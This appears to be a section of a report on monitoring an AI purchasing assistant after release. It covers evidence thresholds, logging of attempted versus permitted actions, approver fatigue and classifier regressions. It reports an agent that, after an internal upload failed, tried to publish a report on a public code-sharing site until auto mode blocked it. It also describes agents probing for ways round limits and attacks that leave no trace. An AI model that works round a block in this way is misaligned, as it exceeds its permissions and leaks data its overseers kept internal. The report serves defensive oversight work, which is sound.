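When the success rate is near 50 percent, testing for a five-point gap takes about 400 outcomes. A sample of that size would reveal a true five-point gap only about half the time, and finding it four times out of five takes about 800 outcomes. The bound of 2,400 that Lovén and colleagues use is higher because it is more cautious. The same gap takes fewer outcomes to detect when success is more common, but the gaps that matter are then smaller. Near the payment threshold of 0.92, a one-point gap takes about 2,800 outcomes. Each confidence value needs its own sample, so an assistant that sometimes reports 0.8 and sometimes 0.9 needs two.

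A company often can't verify a threshold for high-stakes payments from its own data, and the developer will probably replace the model before enough invoices have arrived. Test cases can supply more examples of known errors, but they don't show how common those errors are in the company's mail. Until the company has enough evidence, it should leave these payments to an employee or reduce how much a mistake can cost.

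### What to watch after release

After release, the company should log both what the assistant proposes and what the software lets through. *ResidualAuth* (2026) similarly distinguishes unauthorised attempts from unauthorised effects. If attempts rise while effects stay at zero, the software is still blocking unauthorised actions, but the model has become worse at resisting attacks or more attacks are arriving. The log should list every action, because a later action can hide an earlier one. Zhang and colleagues found that some attacks left no trace in the final state of the simulated accounts.

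If an employee who used to approve 90 percent of the assistant's proposed payments now approves 98 percent, either the proposals have improved or the employee has stopped reading them. The company can find out by occasionally showing a fake payment with an obvious error, which the software cancels even if the employee approves it. Standing permissions also need checking, because they let the assistant act without asking. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking, and Anthropic reports that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

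Repeated refused calls can mean that the policy blocks something the work requires, that the agent is looking for a way around a limit, or that an attack is under way. The pattern of refusals helps to tell these apart. The same refusal across many tasks suggests a fault in the policy. Several different calls with the same purpose suggest that the agent is looking for a way around a limit. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked it. Refusals that begin just after the agent opens a particular email suggest an attack. But some repetition is normal. In Davidovich and colleagues' strictest setting, a third of the runs had at least one refused action, and runs that hit the network limit had 10.5 network refusals on average.

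After any change to the model, the reviewer or the prompt, the company should rerun the same test cases and compare the results case by case, because totals can hide new errors. When Jing and colleagues changed how their reviewing models had to format decisions, five of six runs showed some lawful requests succeeding that had failed before and others failing that had worked. The net change ranged from 3 fewer completed requests to 27 more, out of 80. Anthropic saw a smaller effect of the same kind when it strengthened auto mode's classifier. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. New failures deserve attention even when the total improves, particularly if the new version lets through a forged invoice that the old one stopped.

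New tools and data sources often arrive without trust labels. If finance staff connect a second mailbox or a new invoicing service, the software must handle the new data before anyone has written a rule for it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the software let an action through whenever it couldn't identify the record involved. With the records split among 15 agents, this happened in 19 of 168 cases. Refusing all actions on unidentified records would have prevented this but also blocked some legitimate work. For payments, the purchasing assistant's software should treat unlabelled data as untrusted and count how often it encounters any. A sudden rise in that count usually means someone has connected a new source without labelling it.
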